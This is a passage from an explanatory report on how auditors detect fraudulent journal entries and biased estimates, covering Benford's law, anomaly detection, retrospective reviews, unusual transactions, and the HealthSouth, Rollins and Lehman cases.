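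The error rates in the table are hypothetical. A real auditor would know how many entries a filter flagged, but not how many frauds it missed. The auditor could easily keep tightening the filter until the workload is convenient, without noticing how many fraudulent entries have dropped out. At the oven company, an auditor who required two of the five characteristics could shorten the list dramatically but exclude the invented sale.

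### Benford's law

Some auditors search for invented amounts by counting digits. In many collections of figures, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law, named after the physicist Frank Benford, gives the expected share of numbers with first digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*):

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share (%) | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

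Steady growth helps explain the pattern. If a business's annual sales grow by 10 per cent a year, they take more than seven years to rise from $100,000 to $200,000, and the figure begins with 1 throughout that time. It begins with 9 for only about a year, as sales rise from $900,000 to $1 million. Amounts that range from a few dollars to several million often come close to this pattern.

An employee at the oven company could avoid the approval needed above $10,000 by splitting large entries into pieces of a little over $9,000. Benford's law predicts that about 549 of 12,000 entries will begin with 9, and chance alone would rarely change that number by more than about 50. If the auditor counts 700, the excess probably has another cause, which might be a dishonest employee or a popular spare part that costs $95. The auditor has to look at the entries to find out.

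Ledgers can deviate from Benford's law for many reasons other than fraud. The oven company sells more than 1,300 ovens a year at $15,000 each, so the amount of every one of those sales begins with 1. Other fixed prices, monthly rents and minimum charges have similar effects. Benford's law is therefore more useful for amounts that vary freely than for amounts set by a price list.

The test is also poor at detecting a small number of false entries. In the ledger of 1,000,000 entries, about 45,757 amounts should begin with 9, and chance variation has a standard deviation of about 209. Even if all 20 false entries began with 9, the difference would not be noticeable. But 1,000 honest sales of a $95 part would push the count almost five standard deviations above the prediction, and the test would flag it. Digit tests are better suited to schemes in which somebody invents hundreds of amounts, particularly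 amounts just below a limit.

### Anomaly detection by machine learning

A filter based on fixed criteria can find only combinations that the auditor thought of in advance. Anomaly detection software instead learns what most entries in the ledger look like and ranks each entry by how far it departs from that pattern. A $9,000 payment might be normal for the repairs account and for a particular clerk, but highly unusual for that clerk in that account on a Sunday.

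One common method, called an isolation forest, divides the entries at random. It might first separate amounts above $80,000 from the rest, then entries in the warranty account, then entries made after 6 p.m. It continues until each entry is alone, then repeats the process many times. An unusual entry tends to be alone after only a few divisions, so entries that take fewer divisions on average get higher anomaly scores. Another method uses a neural network called an autoencoder, which compresses each entry into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The network learns to reconstruct common kinds of entry well but makes larger errors on rare ones, and the size of the error is the anomaly score.

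Neither method needs examples of past fraud, which is a considerable advantage because few companies have enough confirmed false entries to train software on. But without such examples, the score measures how unusual an entry is, not whether it is dishonest. When the oven company buys a new factory, the entry will probably rank near the top even if it is honest, while a false entry that resembles hundreds of honest ones may rank in the middle.

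The scarcity of confirmed frauds also makes such software hard to evaluate. Developers often plant artificial entries in a real ledger and count how many the software finds. The result depends heavily on how they make these entries. Random combinations of accounts that no accountant would use are easy to detect, but a finance chief committing fraud would choose the combination that looked most normal. If the ledger already contained a real fraud that nobody had noticed, the developers would count it as an honest entry and lower the score of any software that flagged it.

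The auditor must still choose how many of the top-ranked entries to examine, and the rarity of fraud is again a problem. If a ledger contains 20 false entries and the auditor examines the 500 with the highest scores, at least 480 of them, or 96 per cent, will be honest however good the software is. The IAASB mentions anomaly detection as an option for auditors but does not require it. Software can improve the ranking, but someone still has to check the entries against supporting documents such as delivery notes.

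### Why the auditor should be unpredictable

All these calculations assume that the person who makes a false entry does not know how the auditor will search for it. The oven company's finance chief has been through six audits and has seen which documents the auditors request. She may have noticed that they never ask about entries below $50,000. If she splits her false sale into ten entries of $15,000, a filter with that threshold will find none of them, whatever its past success rate.

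Paragraph 43 of ISA 240 (Revised) requires the auditor to include an element of unpredictability when selecting the nature, timing and extent of procedures. Paragraph A126 explains that people who know the usual procedures may be better placed to conceal fraud. The IAASB suggests, for example, that auditors test accounts too small to be material, lower their thresholds, visit a location unannounced, change how they draw samples, or run anomaly detection over a whole population. AS 2401 also lists surprise visits and surprise cash counts as possible responses to fraud risk.

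A simple method is to add a random sample of journal entries below the usual threshold. Suppose the oven company has 2,000 manual entries under $50,000, including the ten false ones, and the auditor examines 40 at random. The chance of selecting at least one false entry is about 18 per cent. That is still low, but without the sample it would be zero, and the finance chief could have known that. If she has to prepare convincing support for all ten entries, the fraud takes more work and involves more people who might talk.

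To be unpredictable, the auditor has to spend time on procedures that would otherwise have seemed less productive. Paragraph A127 leaves the amount of unpredictability to professional judgement, so an auditor could comply by making a small change that nobody at the company would notice. A surprise also doesn't work for long. If the auditor lowers a $50,000 threshold to $25,000 every second year, the finance chief can learn that pattern too.

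### HealthSouth

HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran rehabilitation clinics and surgery centres, kept false entries below a threshold that its auditors used. The details come partly from the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed against the company and its founder, Richard Scrushy, in March 2003. The complaint's claims were allegations, but several of the executives and accountants involved pleaded guilty or agreed to do so.

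According to the complaint, HealthSouth overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion from 1999 on. Whenever a quarter's profit fell short of analysts' expectations, senior accountants held what they called a "family meeting" to decide which false entries would fill the gap. The Department of Justice's *Five HealthSouth Officers Charged with Conspiracy to Commit Wire and Securities Fraud* (2003) adds that the participants called the gap the "hole" and the false entries the "dirt".

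They mostly raised revenue indirectly, by reducing the amounts subtracted from it. When a clinic bills a patient $200 and the insurer will pay only $120, the clinic subtracts the other $80 from revenue as a "contractual adjustment". If headquarters cuts that adjustment to $60, revenue rises by $20 without a fictitious patient. The SEC noted that because the adjustment is an estimate, it leaves a limited paper trail and is harder to verify than other revenue entries.

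The accountants then needed matching debits, and recorded many of them as additions to buildings and equipment at individual facilities, under the label "AP Summary". The SEC alleged that they knew the outside auditors questioned such additions only above a certain dollar amount per facility, and kept the false entries below it. They varied the amounts between facilities, because identical increases would have looked suspicious, and passed the figures through several intermediate entries to make them harder to trace. By September 2002, the company had overstated its buildings and equipment by about $800 million, or 10 per cent of its total assets.

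The number of facilities made this possible. The Department of Justice described thousands of false entries involving more than 1,000 facilities. If the accountants had spread $800 million evenly over 1,000 facilities and the fifteen quarters from the start of 1999, each facility would have needed about $53,000 a quarter. The complaint does not give the auditors' threshold. EBSCO's *HealthSouth scandal*, an encyclopedia entry, puts most of the fictitious assets below $5,000 each, but it would take more than 160,000 assets of that size to reach $800 million. Either there were far more fictitious assets than the "thousands" usually mentioned, or larger assets made up much of the total.

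With a separate threshold for each facility, the auditors could not see that the same label appeared at hundreds of them. Adding up all the "AP Summary" items across the company would have given them one enormous total to ask about. Anomaly detection software might have classified the label as normal because it appeared at so many facilities every quarter. Even to calculate the total, the auditors would have needed data taken directly from the system. When they asked for a facility's asset ledger, the accountants produced a new version in which the name of a specific asset replaced "AP Summary".

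The auditors, Ernst & Young, selected at least one of the false additions. According to the SEC, they questioned an asset at one facility during the audit of the 2000 accounts, and the accountants gave them an altered invoice. The (real) original was for a similar amount but belonged to another facility. A plausible document may therefore not be enough. An unannounced visit to the facility would have revealed that the asset was not there. The auditors could also have asked the supplier where it had delivered the equipment, or checked whether HealthSouth had already recorded the same purchase elsewhere.

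Later investigators, who had far more time, put the fraud at a higher figure. Accounting Today's *HealthSouth Report Finds $2.7B in Fraudulent Accounting Entries* reports that a committee set up by the company's board found more than $2.7 billion of false or unsupported entries in a 14-month review. Harvey Kelly, a forensic accountant whose firm spent 23,000 hours on the books, testified that the facilities had sent accurate figures to headquarters, where accountants changed them. He estimated that inflated payments at the facilities accounted for about 80 per cent of the fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Expert Describes Doctoring of Numbers at HealthSouth*. Comparing each facility's submitted figures with those headquarters published would therefore have been a direct test.

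It is less clear how much blame Ernst & Young deserves. In her opening statement at a November 2003 hearing, Representative Diana DeGette alleged that the firm had missed dozens of non-standard entries by the corporate accounting department (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth*, 2004). The board's committee reached no conclusion about whether anyone should have discovered the fraud earlier. A jury acquitted Scrushy of the criminal charges in 2005. Two years later he settled the SEC's civil case for $81 million, and the court permanently barred him from running a public company (SEC, 2007).

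Some employees had tried to report the entries. Michael Vines, who worked in the department that kept the asset records, took allegations of fraud to Ernst & Young, according to Representative James Greenwood, chair of the subcommittee that held the November 2003 hearing. In about November 1999, Diana Henze told the compliance department about journal entries that appeared every quarter, and explained which computer queries would find them. Kelly Cullison, the compliance director, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in October 2003 that she ran the queries and found entries for large dollar amounts, but could not tell whether they were legitimate because she had no access to the supporting documents. She said she passed the complaint to her supervisor, an executive vice-president, who said he would look into it.

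## Comparing earlier estimates with actual results

If the oven company's finance chief estimates repairs at 2 per cent of sales instead of 3, she adds $200,000 to this year's profit without falsifying any documents. The journal entry that records the estimate will have a genuine approval and a supporting spreadsheet, both matching her figure.

The company still has to pay for the repairs. If they cost $600,000, the $400,000 liability runs out and the other $200,000 reduces profit in a later year. In a good year she might do the opposite and estimate 4 per cent, which would lower profit by $200,000 and create a larger liability than the company needs. In a later bad year, she could announce that repairs had cost less than expected, reduce the liability and add the $200,000 back to profit. Accountants call the excess liability a cookie-jar reserve. Either way, total profit over the years stays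 the same, but a lender who looks at any one year is misled.

### The steps of a retrospective review

The auditor first chooses which estimates to review. The oven company may have a dozen, including the useful life of its delivery vans. The warranty estimate is an obvious choice because it is large compared with profit, depends on judgement, and could help managers meet the terms of the bank loan. The IAASB gives a similar example, in which a company estimates its expected credit losses, the money it expects its debtors never to repay. The company's managers use a model with many assumptions that are hard to predict, and investment analysts have aggressive expectations of its profit.

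The auditor next finds out what actually happened. Suppose that two years ago the finance chief expected 400 repairs at $1,000 each. The auditor checks the technicians' job sheets and the suppliers' invoices, and finds 500 repairs at an average cost of $1,200. A summary from the finance department would be weaker evidence, because the finance chief could have recorded some repairs as factory maintenance to make her estimate look accurate.

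Some outcomes aren't known for years. A lawsuit may last through six audits, and even the oven company's two-year warranty is only half over at the next year-end. Under paragraph 28 of ISA 240 (Revised), the auditor can therefore use a later re-estimate when there is no final result yet. The same managers usually make the re-estimate, so the auditor should also look for outside evidence, such as a settlement offer.

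The auditor then measures the difference, here $200,000, and splits it by cause. If the 500 repairs had cost the expected $1,000 each, the bill would have been $500,000. Extra breakdowns therefore account for $100,000 and higher prices for the other $100,000.

That leads to the question of what the managers knew, or could easily have found out, when they made the estimate. If the parts supplier announced its price rise after the company had published its accounts, the finance chief could hardly have allowed for it. If the supplier's letter arrived in November, she left out a cost that she had been told about. The auditor needs dated records to settle this, preferably from outside her department. (Comparing an AI executive's stated purpose for a compute job with its result would depend on dated records in the same way.)

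Finally, the auditor uses the finding in this year's audit. If the finance chief is using 2 per cent again, the auditor has a specific reason to doubt that figure. Paragraph .54 of AS 2401 suggests bringing in a specialist or developing an independent estimate to compare with management's. Adding last year's error to this year's figure would be too crude, because the company may have replaced the faulty part.

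### Five years of a warranty provision

One wrong estimate is poor evidence of bias, because even careful estimates turn out too high or too low. A longer record may be more informative. For example, a hypothetical manufacturer, larger than the oven company, repairs its products free for one year. At each year-end its managers estimate the cost of the repairs still to come, and twelve months later they know the actual cost. The last column of the table assumes that the estimates were accurate before year 1 and that each shortfall reduces the following year's profit.

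| Year | Estimate ($ million) | Outcome ($ million) | Shortfall ($ million) | Shortfall as share of outcome | Effect on that year's profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | +2 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 2 | 14.3% | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 12.0% | −0.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | +0.5 |
| 5 | 13 | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 69.5 | 9.5 | 13.7% | +2 |

The total estimate was 13.7 per cent too low, but almost all the benefit to profit came in year 1. In each later year, the cost of covering the previous year's shortfall roughly cancelled the gain from the new shortfall, while the liability stayed about $2 million too low. A manager who wants to raise profit every year has to underestimate by more each year. WorldCom's accountants reached the limit of this method at the end of 2000, when little remained of the sums set aside for line costs.

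If each estimate was equally likely to be too high or too low, and each year's error was independent of the others, the probability of five underestimates in a row would be (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. That is unlikely enough to deserve an explanation, but an audit firm with 320 clients that all made honest estimates of this kind would expect to see about ten such runs.

The errors may also share a cause. Suppose the cost of a repair rises by 16 per cent a year, and the managers honestly price next year's repairs at this year's cost. Every estimate will be 13.8 per cent below the actual cost (1 − 1/1.16), and five underestimates in a row become almost certain because the managers repeat the same mistake each year.

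An auditor who doesn't yet know whether costs rose can still see how much this possibility matters. Say there is a 30 per cent chance that they rose throughout, in which case each honest estimate had a 90 per cent chance of being too low. Otherwise the chance was 50 per cent each year. The probability of five underestimates is then

0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.20.

So honest managers would produce this run about 1 time in 5, rather than 1 in 32.

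Rising costs would explain the figures but not entirely excuse the managers, who had seen two shortfalls of $2 million by the end of year 3 and should have asked why. The estimates rose and fell with actual repairs every year, so the managers evidently had a good idea of how much repair work was coming, but each estimate was about $2 million too low. Old prices could produce that pattern, and so could a finance chief who subtracts $2 million from the engineers' figure. The repair invoices and the engineers' original figures would help to show which it was.

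In paragraph .64 of AS 2401, the PCAOB asks only for a comparison of the prior year's estimates with actual results. In the audit of year 6, the auditor would compare the year 5 estimate of $13 million with the actual $15 million, but even an unbiased estimate would be too low about half the time. An auditor would see the longer pattern only by keeping the earlier comparisons and looking at them together. Paragraph 28 of the IAASB's standard refers to "previous accounting estimates" and gives no number of years. If the managers now propose $15 million for year 6 and the old ratio of outcomes to estimates continues, repairs will cost about $17.4 million. The auditor should ask the managers what they have changed since last year and check the answer against recent invoices.

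### Error, unconscious bias and intent

The comparison could show the same $2 million shortfall for very different reasons. A clerk may have typed the wrong failure rate, which is an error. An engineer who designed a new part may sincerely expect it to fail less often than the test results suggest. That is management bias, even though it is unintentional. Or the finance chief may know that the engineers expect repairs to cost $15 million and record $13 million to reach a profit target, which is fraud.

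To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know how the managers arrived at the figure. An estimate that fell from $15 million to $13 million on the day the draft accounts came in $2 million short of target would be hard to explain as optimism. In paragraph .65, the PCAOB gives a similar example, in which information suggests that managers may order adjustments to reach a specified earnings target. Under that paragraph, an auditor who identifies possible bias must evaluate whether the circumstances behind it represent a risk of material misstatement due to fraud. The auditor does not have to prove intent at this stage. The IAASB notes that forensic skills may help in judging whether bias is intentional.

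The average error can hide intentional bias. If a manager overestimates repairs by $2 million in good years and underestimates them by $2 million in bad ones, the errors may add up to zero over a decade. Auditors can learn more by comparing each year's error with the profit the company would have reported without it, and with the profit target.

A manager may also spread bias over several estimates. To add the $100,000 of profit that the bank's terms require, the oven company's finance chief could cut the warranty estimate by $40,000, the allowance for unpaid bills by $30,000 and the write-down of unsold ovens by $40,000. Each estimate might seem reasonable on its own, but together the cuts add $110,000 to profit. Paragraph 51 of ISA 240 (Revised) therefore requires an auditor who finds signs of possible bias to re-evaluate the estimates as a whole.

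### Where the review comes in the audit

AS 2401 directs the review to estimates in significant accounts and disclosures where the auditor has already assessed a fraud risk. This saves work but depends on the auditor having spotted the risk. An auditor who saw no reason to suspect the manufacturer's warranty estimate would not have to compare $13 million with $15 million, and could miss the evidence that would have raised suspicion.

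The IAASB avoids this by making the review part of risk assessment. Auditors adjust the amount of work to each estimate's characteristics, so an estimate for December's electricity bill needs less attention than one for a lawsuit. If the auditor later identifies indicators of possible bias, paragraph 50 requires the auditor to evaluate whether they may represent a fraud risk. The evidence from the review is also relevant to that evaluation.

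Both boards have separate standards for auditing this year's estimates. The PCAOB's is AS 2501, under which auditors evaluate the significant assumptions and data behind an estimate, however accurate the company's past estimates were. Paragraph .63 of AS 2401 also refers auditors to AS 2810, on evaluating audit results, where paragraphs .24 to .27 cover assessing bias in estimates and its effect on the financial statements.

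The IAASB's equivalent is ISA 540 (Revised). Its paragraph 14 requires auditors to review how earlier estimates turned out, to help assess the risk of misstatement from any cause, so one comparison can serve both this standard and ISA 240 (Revised). Paragraph 32 requires auditors to consider whether managers' judgements indicate possible bias, even if each is reasonable by itself. Under paragraph 50 of ISA 240 (Revised), auditors then consider whether the findings from that work could mean fraud.

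### The hindsight objection

Managers can object that hindsight makes any wrong estimate look careless. A good estimate may miss because of bad luck, and people who know an outcome tend to overrate how predictable it was. In *法官對審計品質之評估*, a Taiwanese study of how judges assess audit quality, 杜 and 林 found this hindsight bias among judges, though it was weaker in those with more experience. Auditors do different work from judges, but they also know the outcome when they review last year's warranty estimate, so they may make the same mistake.

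The PCAOB replies that hindsight provides additional information about whether managers may be biased in making the *current* estimates. Both boards add that the review is not meant to question the auditor's earlier judgements if they were sound on the information available at the time. This reassurance is useful because the same audit firm usually accepted last year's figure, and a partner who expected blame for it would have a reason to prefer an innocent explanation.

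Neither board gives managers the same reassurance. Managers have to rely on the auditor to ask what could have been known when the estimate was made, and on the rule that a bad result indicates, at most, possible bias. To limit the effect of hindsight, the auditor could gather the evidence from that time before looking at the outcome. A colleague who has not seen the repair bills could also judge whether the original estimate was reasonable.

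### How a company's record affects auditors

Accurate past estimates may make auditors less careful. Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright, in *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors’ Scrutiny*, tested this on 63 senior auditors, 90 per cent of them from the four largest accounting firms. Each had to judge the value of a hypothetical company's stake in a young medical business, with no market price to refer to. The value depended on a discount rate, which converts future cash into a present value. A lower rate gives a higher value. Management wanted 11 per cent and supported it with three comparison companies. The one most like the medical business had a rate of 14.5 per cent, and the two less similar ones had 10.5 and 9 per cent.

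The researchers told some of the auditors that management's valuations of other investments had later proved accurate. They told the rest that management had had to cut those earlier valuations once market prices became available. In a second experiment with 62 auditors, the earlier estimate concerned obsolete inventory, which has even less to do with the value of a medical business. The auditors rated the scrutiny they would apply on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 meant a typical amount:

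| | Accurate record | Inaccurate record |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny, main experiment | 5.33 | 6.57 |
| Discount rate chosen, main experiment | 12.38% | 14.03% |
| Scrutiny, second experiment | 5.13 | 7.27 |
| Discount rate chosen, second experiment | 12.39% | 13.53% |

The difference in scrutiny is consistent with the standards, under which a poor record should make an auditor look harder. The difference in discount rates is a problem, because the old estimates had no bearing on which comparison companies were suitable. In the main experiment, it increased the average gain on the investment from about $3.7 million to $6.7 million. Ten audit partners who assessed the case before learning about management's record chose an average discount rate of 14.7 per cent, which suggests that the good record caused most of the difference. However, the comparison is rough because the partners had much more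 experience than the other participants.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that required retrospective reviews may therefore let some material misstatements go undetected. A manager could exploit this by making small estimates honestly for years and then biasing a large one. But the experiments don't show that the reviews do more harm than good. The auditors worked alone on a hypothetical case, and none of them compared earlier and current versions of the same estimate, which the manufacturer's auditor would do.

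The order of the work may matter. The researchers also gave the case to ten senior auditors who learned about management's record only after assessing the evidence, and none changed the discount rate. The group was small, but the result suggests assessing this year's evidence before looking at the company's record. That order is awkward under ISA 240 (Revised), which places the review of past estimates in the early work on risk. An audit team could divide the tasks, with one member reviewing old estimates while another, who has not seen the results, assesses the new ones.

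Looking too hard for bias can also make auditors less alert to imprecision. *Does emphasizing management bias decrease auditors' sensitivity to measurement imprecision?* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants played a role like an auditor's. A one-sided emphasis on bias made them less alert to imprecision when managers had weaker incentives to distort the figures. If repairs could plausibly cost anything between $11 million and $18 million, an estimate of $13 million is risky even when the manager behind it is unbiased.

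Auditors may also find a problem and then do little about it. *Improving Auditors’ Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management’s Estimate Assumptions* (Austin, Hammersley and Ricci, 2019) says that auditors appear to dismiss evidence against management's assumptions because they begin with a preference for supporting its accounting. When the PCAOB was replacing three older standards on estimates with the present AS 2501, it similarly warned that auditors may anchor on management's figure, meaning they start from it and do not move far enough away. An auditor could record the manufacturer's five shortfalls in the file and still accept $15 million for year 6. That would be harder if the auditor had worked out a figure independently before seeing management's.

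### What insurers' revisions reveal

Insurance is an unusually good setting for testing whether such comparisons reveal manipulation. US property insurers must estimate what they will eventually pay on claims, some of which take years to settle, and report their later revisions. Researchers can therefore compare first estimates with revised ones at many companies.

In *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve Errors*, Eastman (2017) compared earlier reserve estimates with actual results for insurers that had a target for their financial strength rating, a grade of their ability to pay claims. Insurers below their target tended to set reserves in a way that increased reported income, but he found no evidence of reserve management among those at or above it. This pattern is more informative than the errors alone, because there is no obvious reason for ordinary forecasting mistakes to depend on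 whether an insurer has reached its target.

The cause of an error is still hard to establish. *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error* (2012) tested several suspected motives together, using two definitions of the error, and found that many earlier conclusions depended on the definition and on the restricted setting of the test. Financially weak insurers did under-reserve more than others, but the results cast doubt on the idea that insurers manipulate reserves to escape monitoring by regulators. Insurers also increased reserves for tax purposes and to reduce the effect of rules that held down their prices, so an auditor who looked only for estimates that were too low would have missed both practices.

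These studies use data on many insurers, while an auditor has one company with perhaps five usable comparisons. The studies support looking for a link between errors and incentives, but they do not establish how large an error at a particular company must be to be suspicious.

### Rollins

Changes to reserves can also alter reported earnings by amounts too small for auditors to notice in a retrospective review. Rollins, a US pest control company, reduced its accounting reserves without support in the first quarter of 2016 and the second quarter of 2017, according to the SEC's *Atlanta-Based Pest Control Company, Former CFO Charged with Improper Earnings Management* (2022). Rollins cut the reserves by enough to round earnings per share up to the next cent, aiming to meet analysts' consensus estimates.

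Because earnings per share are rounded to the nearest cent, a small sum can determine whether a company meets analysts' expectations. Suppose a company with 200 million shares has earned about $35 million in a quarter, or 17.4 cents a share, and analysts expect 18. Another $200,000 after tax would add a tenth of a cent a share, bringing the figure to 17.5 cents, which rounds to 18. For a company with those earnings, $200,000 is well within the uncertainty of most good-faith estimates.

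The SEC found that the chief financial officer, Paul Edward Northen, had directed the adjustments without analysing the relevant accounting criteria or adequately recording his reasons. Rollins also made entries without adequate documentation in several other quarters between 2016 and 2018. In April 2022 the company agreed to pay $8 million and Northen $100,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The case came from an SEC programme that uses data analysis to search for violations affecting earnings per share.

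An auditor who compared year-end reserves with later payments might have found nothing wrong at a company like this. Managers can make and reverse a change in the first or second quarter, before the year-end estimate exists, and a reserve may turn out to be adequate even after an improper reduction. The auditor would be more likely to find the problem by listing every change to reserves during the year, asking for the analysis behind each one, and checking whether earnings per share would have rounded to a lower cent without the change.

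## Testing the business purpose of unusual transactions

A company can also use a real transaction to reach a profit target. On 30 December, the oven company's finance chief sells 20 ovens to a friendly distributor for $300,000. The ovens cost $180,000 to make, so the sale raises profit from $1 million to $1.12 million, just above the level the bank's loan terms require. The distributor signs an order, a lorry delivers the ovens, and the journal entry matches the paperwork. But the finance chief has privately promised to take the ovens back in January, so the company has in effect only lent them.

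An auditor who only compared the entry with the order and the delivery note would find nothing wrong. To see the problem, the auditor has to ask why the company made the deal.

### Finding the transactions

Under paragraph .66 of AS 2401, whether a significant transaction is unusual depends on what is normal for the company. A property developer sells buildings regularly, but the oven company might sell one once in twenty years. Selling ovens is its normal business, so the December sale counts as unusual only because of its timing and its size, since this distributor usually buys two ovens a year. The PCAOB sets no amount above which a transaction is significant.

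Companies don't normally keep a list of their unusual transactions, so the auditor has to compile one. The PCAOB mentions several sources, including questions to management and others, board minutes, and journal entry testing, which might flag the December sale as a large addition to revenue in the last week of the year. The auditor must also learn how the company accounts for such transactions and what controls it has over them. If there is a fraud risk in revenue, the PCAOB suggests asking sales staff or in-house lawyers about shipments near the end of the period and any unusual terms. A sales representative might mention that the distributor has no room to store 20 ovens.

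The following month's records can help too. The IAASB lists unusually high refunds or credit notes at the start of the next period as one of the trends auditors may look for near the end of an audit. If the distributor returns the ovens on 10 January and the auditor finishes in March, the credit note will be in the ledger before the audit ends, unless the finance chief has delayed it.

The search may also turn up related parties, which are people or organizations with close enough ties to the company to influence its dealings or be influenced by it. Typical examples are a director's family and a business that she controls. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 18* (2014), a release introducing new rules on related parties and unusual transactions, quotes an SEC opinion on why such ties matter. In an ordinary deal, one may assume that each side looks after its own interests, but "this assumption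 breaks down when the parties are related". If the finance chief's brother owns the distributor, it may accept ovens it has no use for.

The rest of the test applies only to transactions the auditor has identified, so a transaction missed at this stage gets no further scrutiny under these rules.

### Comparing the deal with the explanation

Paragraph .66A requires the auditor to design and perform procedures to understand the business purpose, or lack of one, of each identified transaction. The procedures must include reading the underlying documents and evaluating whether the terms match the explanations given for the transaction. Suppose the finance chief says the distributor is stocking up for a busy spring, but the order gives it 180 days to pay when other customers get 30. She may have a commercial reason for the longer terms, such as winning a new customer, but her explanation so far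 doesn't account for them.

An unwritten promise won't appear in the order, so the PCAOB refers auditors to its standard on confirmations. Under that standard, auditors should consider asking the other party to confirm the terms of a risky unusual transaction, including any side agreement. This works well if the distributor is honest, but one that is part of the scheme may send a false confirmation, a risk noted in paragraph .10.

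The auditor must also determine whether the company authorized and approved the transaction under its own policies, and evaluate whether the other party can afford it. A footnote to AS 2401 suggests using audited accounts, regulators' reports, financial publications and tax returns, if available. If the distributor sold $250,000 of equipment last year and has $20,000 in the bank, it probably cannot pay $300,000 for ovens unless it resells them quickly. This check is useful because the finance chief has less control over the distributor's accounts than over her own company's.

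The auditor must also do whatever else the risk requires. For the December sale, the auditor might visit the distributor's warehouse in February to see whether the ovens are still there.

### What the transaction may reveal

The auditor then has to judge whether the purpose suggests fraud. Paragraph .67 lists nine matters to evaluate.

One warning sign is needless complexity. If the ovens pass through a leasing subsidiary and two unrelated companies on their way to the distributor, the extra steps may be there to hide the return. Tax or foreign law can also complicate an honest deal, so the auditor needs to find out what each participant contributes.

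Four of the matters concern the other parties to the transaction. They may be related parties whose accounts the company does not combine with its own, or related parties that management had not disclosed to the auditor. They may be unable to support the transaction without the company's help. If the oven company lends the distributor the $300,000, for example, it is paying for its own ovens. The auditor must also consider whether the transaction involves a party that is not a related party by definition, but with whom either side can get terms that a clearly independent party might not. A friend of the finance chief could be such a party even with no family or business tie that the accounting rules recognize.

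A transaction may also lack economic substance, by itself or as part of a series. The PCAOB gives the example of a transaction that a company enters into shortly before a period ends and unwinds shortly afterward. At the oven company, the December sale and the January return might each look ordinary, but together they leave both businesses in the same position as before, and the only lasting effect is on the accounts for 31 December.

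The auditor also considers management's motives, evaluating whether the transaction enables the company to achieve financial targets and whether management cares more about a particular accounting treatment than about the economics of the deal. The effect on a target is weak evidence by itself, because every profitable sale in December has that effect. A deal that makes no sense without the target is more worrying. The auditor could ask the finance chief why the sale could not have waited until the distributor needed the ovens.

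The last matter is whether management has discussed the transaction and its accounting with the audit committee or the board. A yes is reassuring here but a warning sign for the other eight matters. The PCAOB gives no formula for combining the answers, and an honest transaction could show more warning signs than a fraudulent one.

Under paragraph .67A, the auditor must separately evaluate whether the company has properly accounted for the transaction and disclosed it, even if its purpose is legitimate. An honest finance chief who had openly given the distributor a right to return the ovens might still have recorded the revenue too early.

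### The 2014 amendments

Much of this detail dates from June 2014, when the PCAOB amended its fraud standard and replaced its standard on related parties. The board had concluded that its existing rules required too few procedures and directed too little effort to the riskiest transactions. The old standard on related parties gave examples of procedures auditors could perform, and these had barely changed since 1975. The amount of work therefore varied widely between audits.

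The board pointed to frauds over several decades that involved related parties, unusual transactions or companies' financial dealings with their own executives, including those at Enron, Tyco, Refco and WorldCom. It was particularly concerned about transactions near the end of a reporting period whose legal form differs from their economic substance. It also cited a study of SEC fraud cases from 1998 to 2007, 89 per cent of which named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both. That figure supports testing what senior managers do, but it doesn't measure how often their unusual transactions are fraudulent.

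The evidence was stronger for related parties than for unusual transactions with outsiders. Most of the failures the PCAOB described from its inspections and disciplinary cases concerned related parties, and many occurred at smaller audit firms. In some, the auditors had not learned the business purpose of the transactions. When the board asked for data on the likely costs and benefits of the changes, commenters gave only opinions.

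The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rules on Auditing Standard No. 18* (2014) followed in October. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), a US membership body for audit firms, then told its members in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2014 Audit Cycle* that the changes applied to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2014. Auditors now also have to understand the company's financial relationships with its executive officers, such as bonuses that depend on profit, but they do not have to judge whether the pay is reasonable.

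### The shorter international rule

Paragraph 52 of ISA 240 (Revised) requires the auditor to evaluate whether the business rationale for a significant unusual transaction, or the lack of one, suggests that the company entered into it to report fraudulently or to conceal theft. Paragraph A153, which is guidance, lists six indicators: complexity; missing discussion with the board and poor documentation; more emphasis on the accounting treatment than on the economics; related parties that nobody has properly reviewed; activities without a logical rationale; and counterparties that are previously unidentified related parties or lack financial strength.

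The US text, AS 2401, adds minimum steps. The auditor has to read the documents, check the approval and assess the other party's finances, and a reviewer can see from the file whether that happened. An auditor under paragraph 52 would often do the same work but could argue that a particular step was unnecessary. The PCAOB also lists three warning signs that paragraph A153 does not: a transaction that helps to meet a financial target, a linked series that soon unwinds, and favourable terms for someone who isn't formally a related party. All three are relevant to the December sale. The two sets of rules differ less on related parties, because the IAASB has a separate standard on them, ISA 550.

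Both boards leave the hardest decisions to the auditor, who must judge which transactions are significant, which are unusual, and how much contrary evidence is enough to reject management's explanation. The longer US list makes it harder to overlook a question, but an auditor could still answer all nine briefly and accept the transaction.

### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, used transactions it called Repo 105 to make its debts look smaller at the end of each quarter. After the bank filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, the court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate. His *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) describes how the transactions worked.

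An ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, is a short-term loan. A bank hands over bonds for cash and agrees to repay the cash with interest and take back the bonds a few days later. Banks use repos every day to raise money. The bonds stay on the bank's balance sheet, and the debt appears there too.

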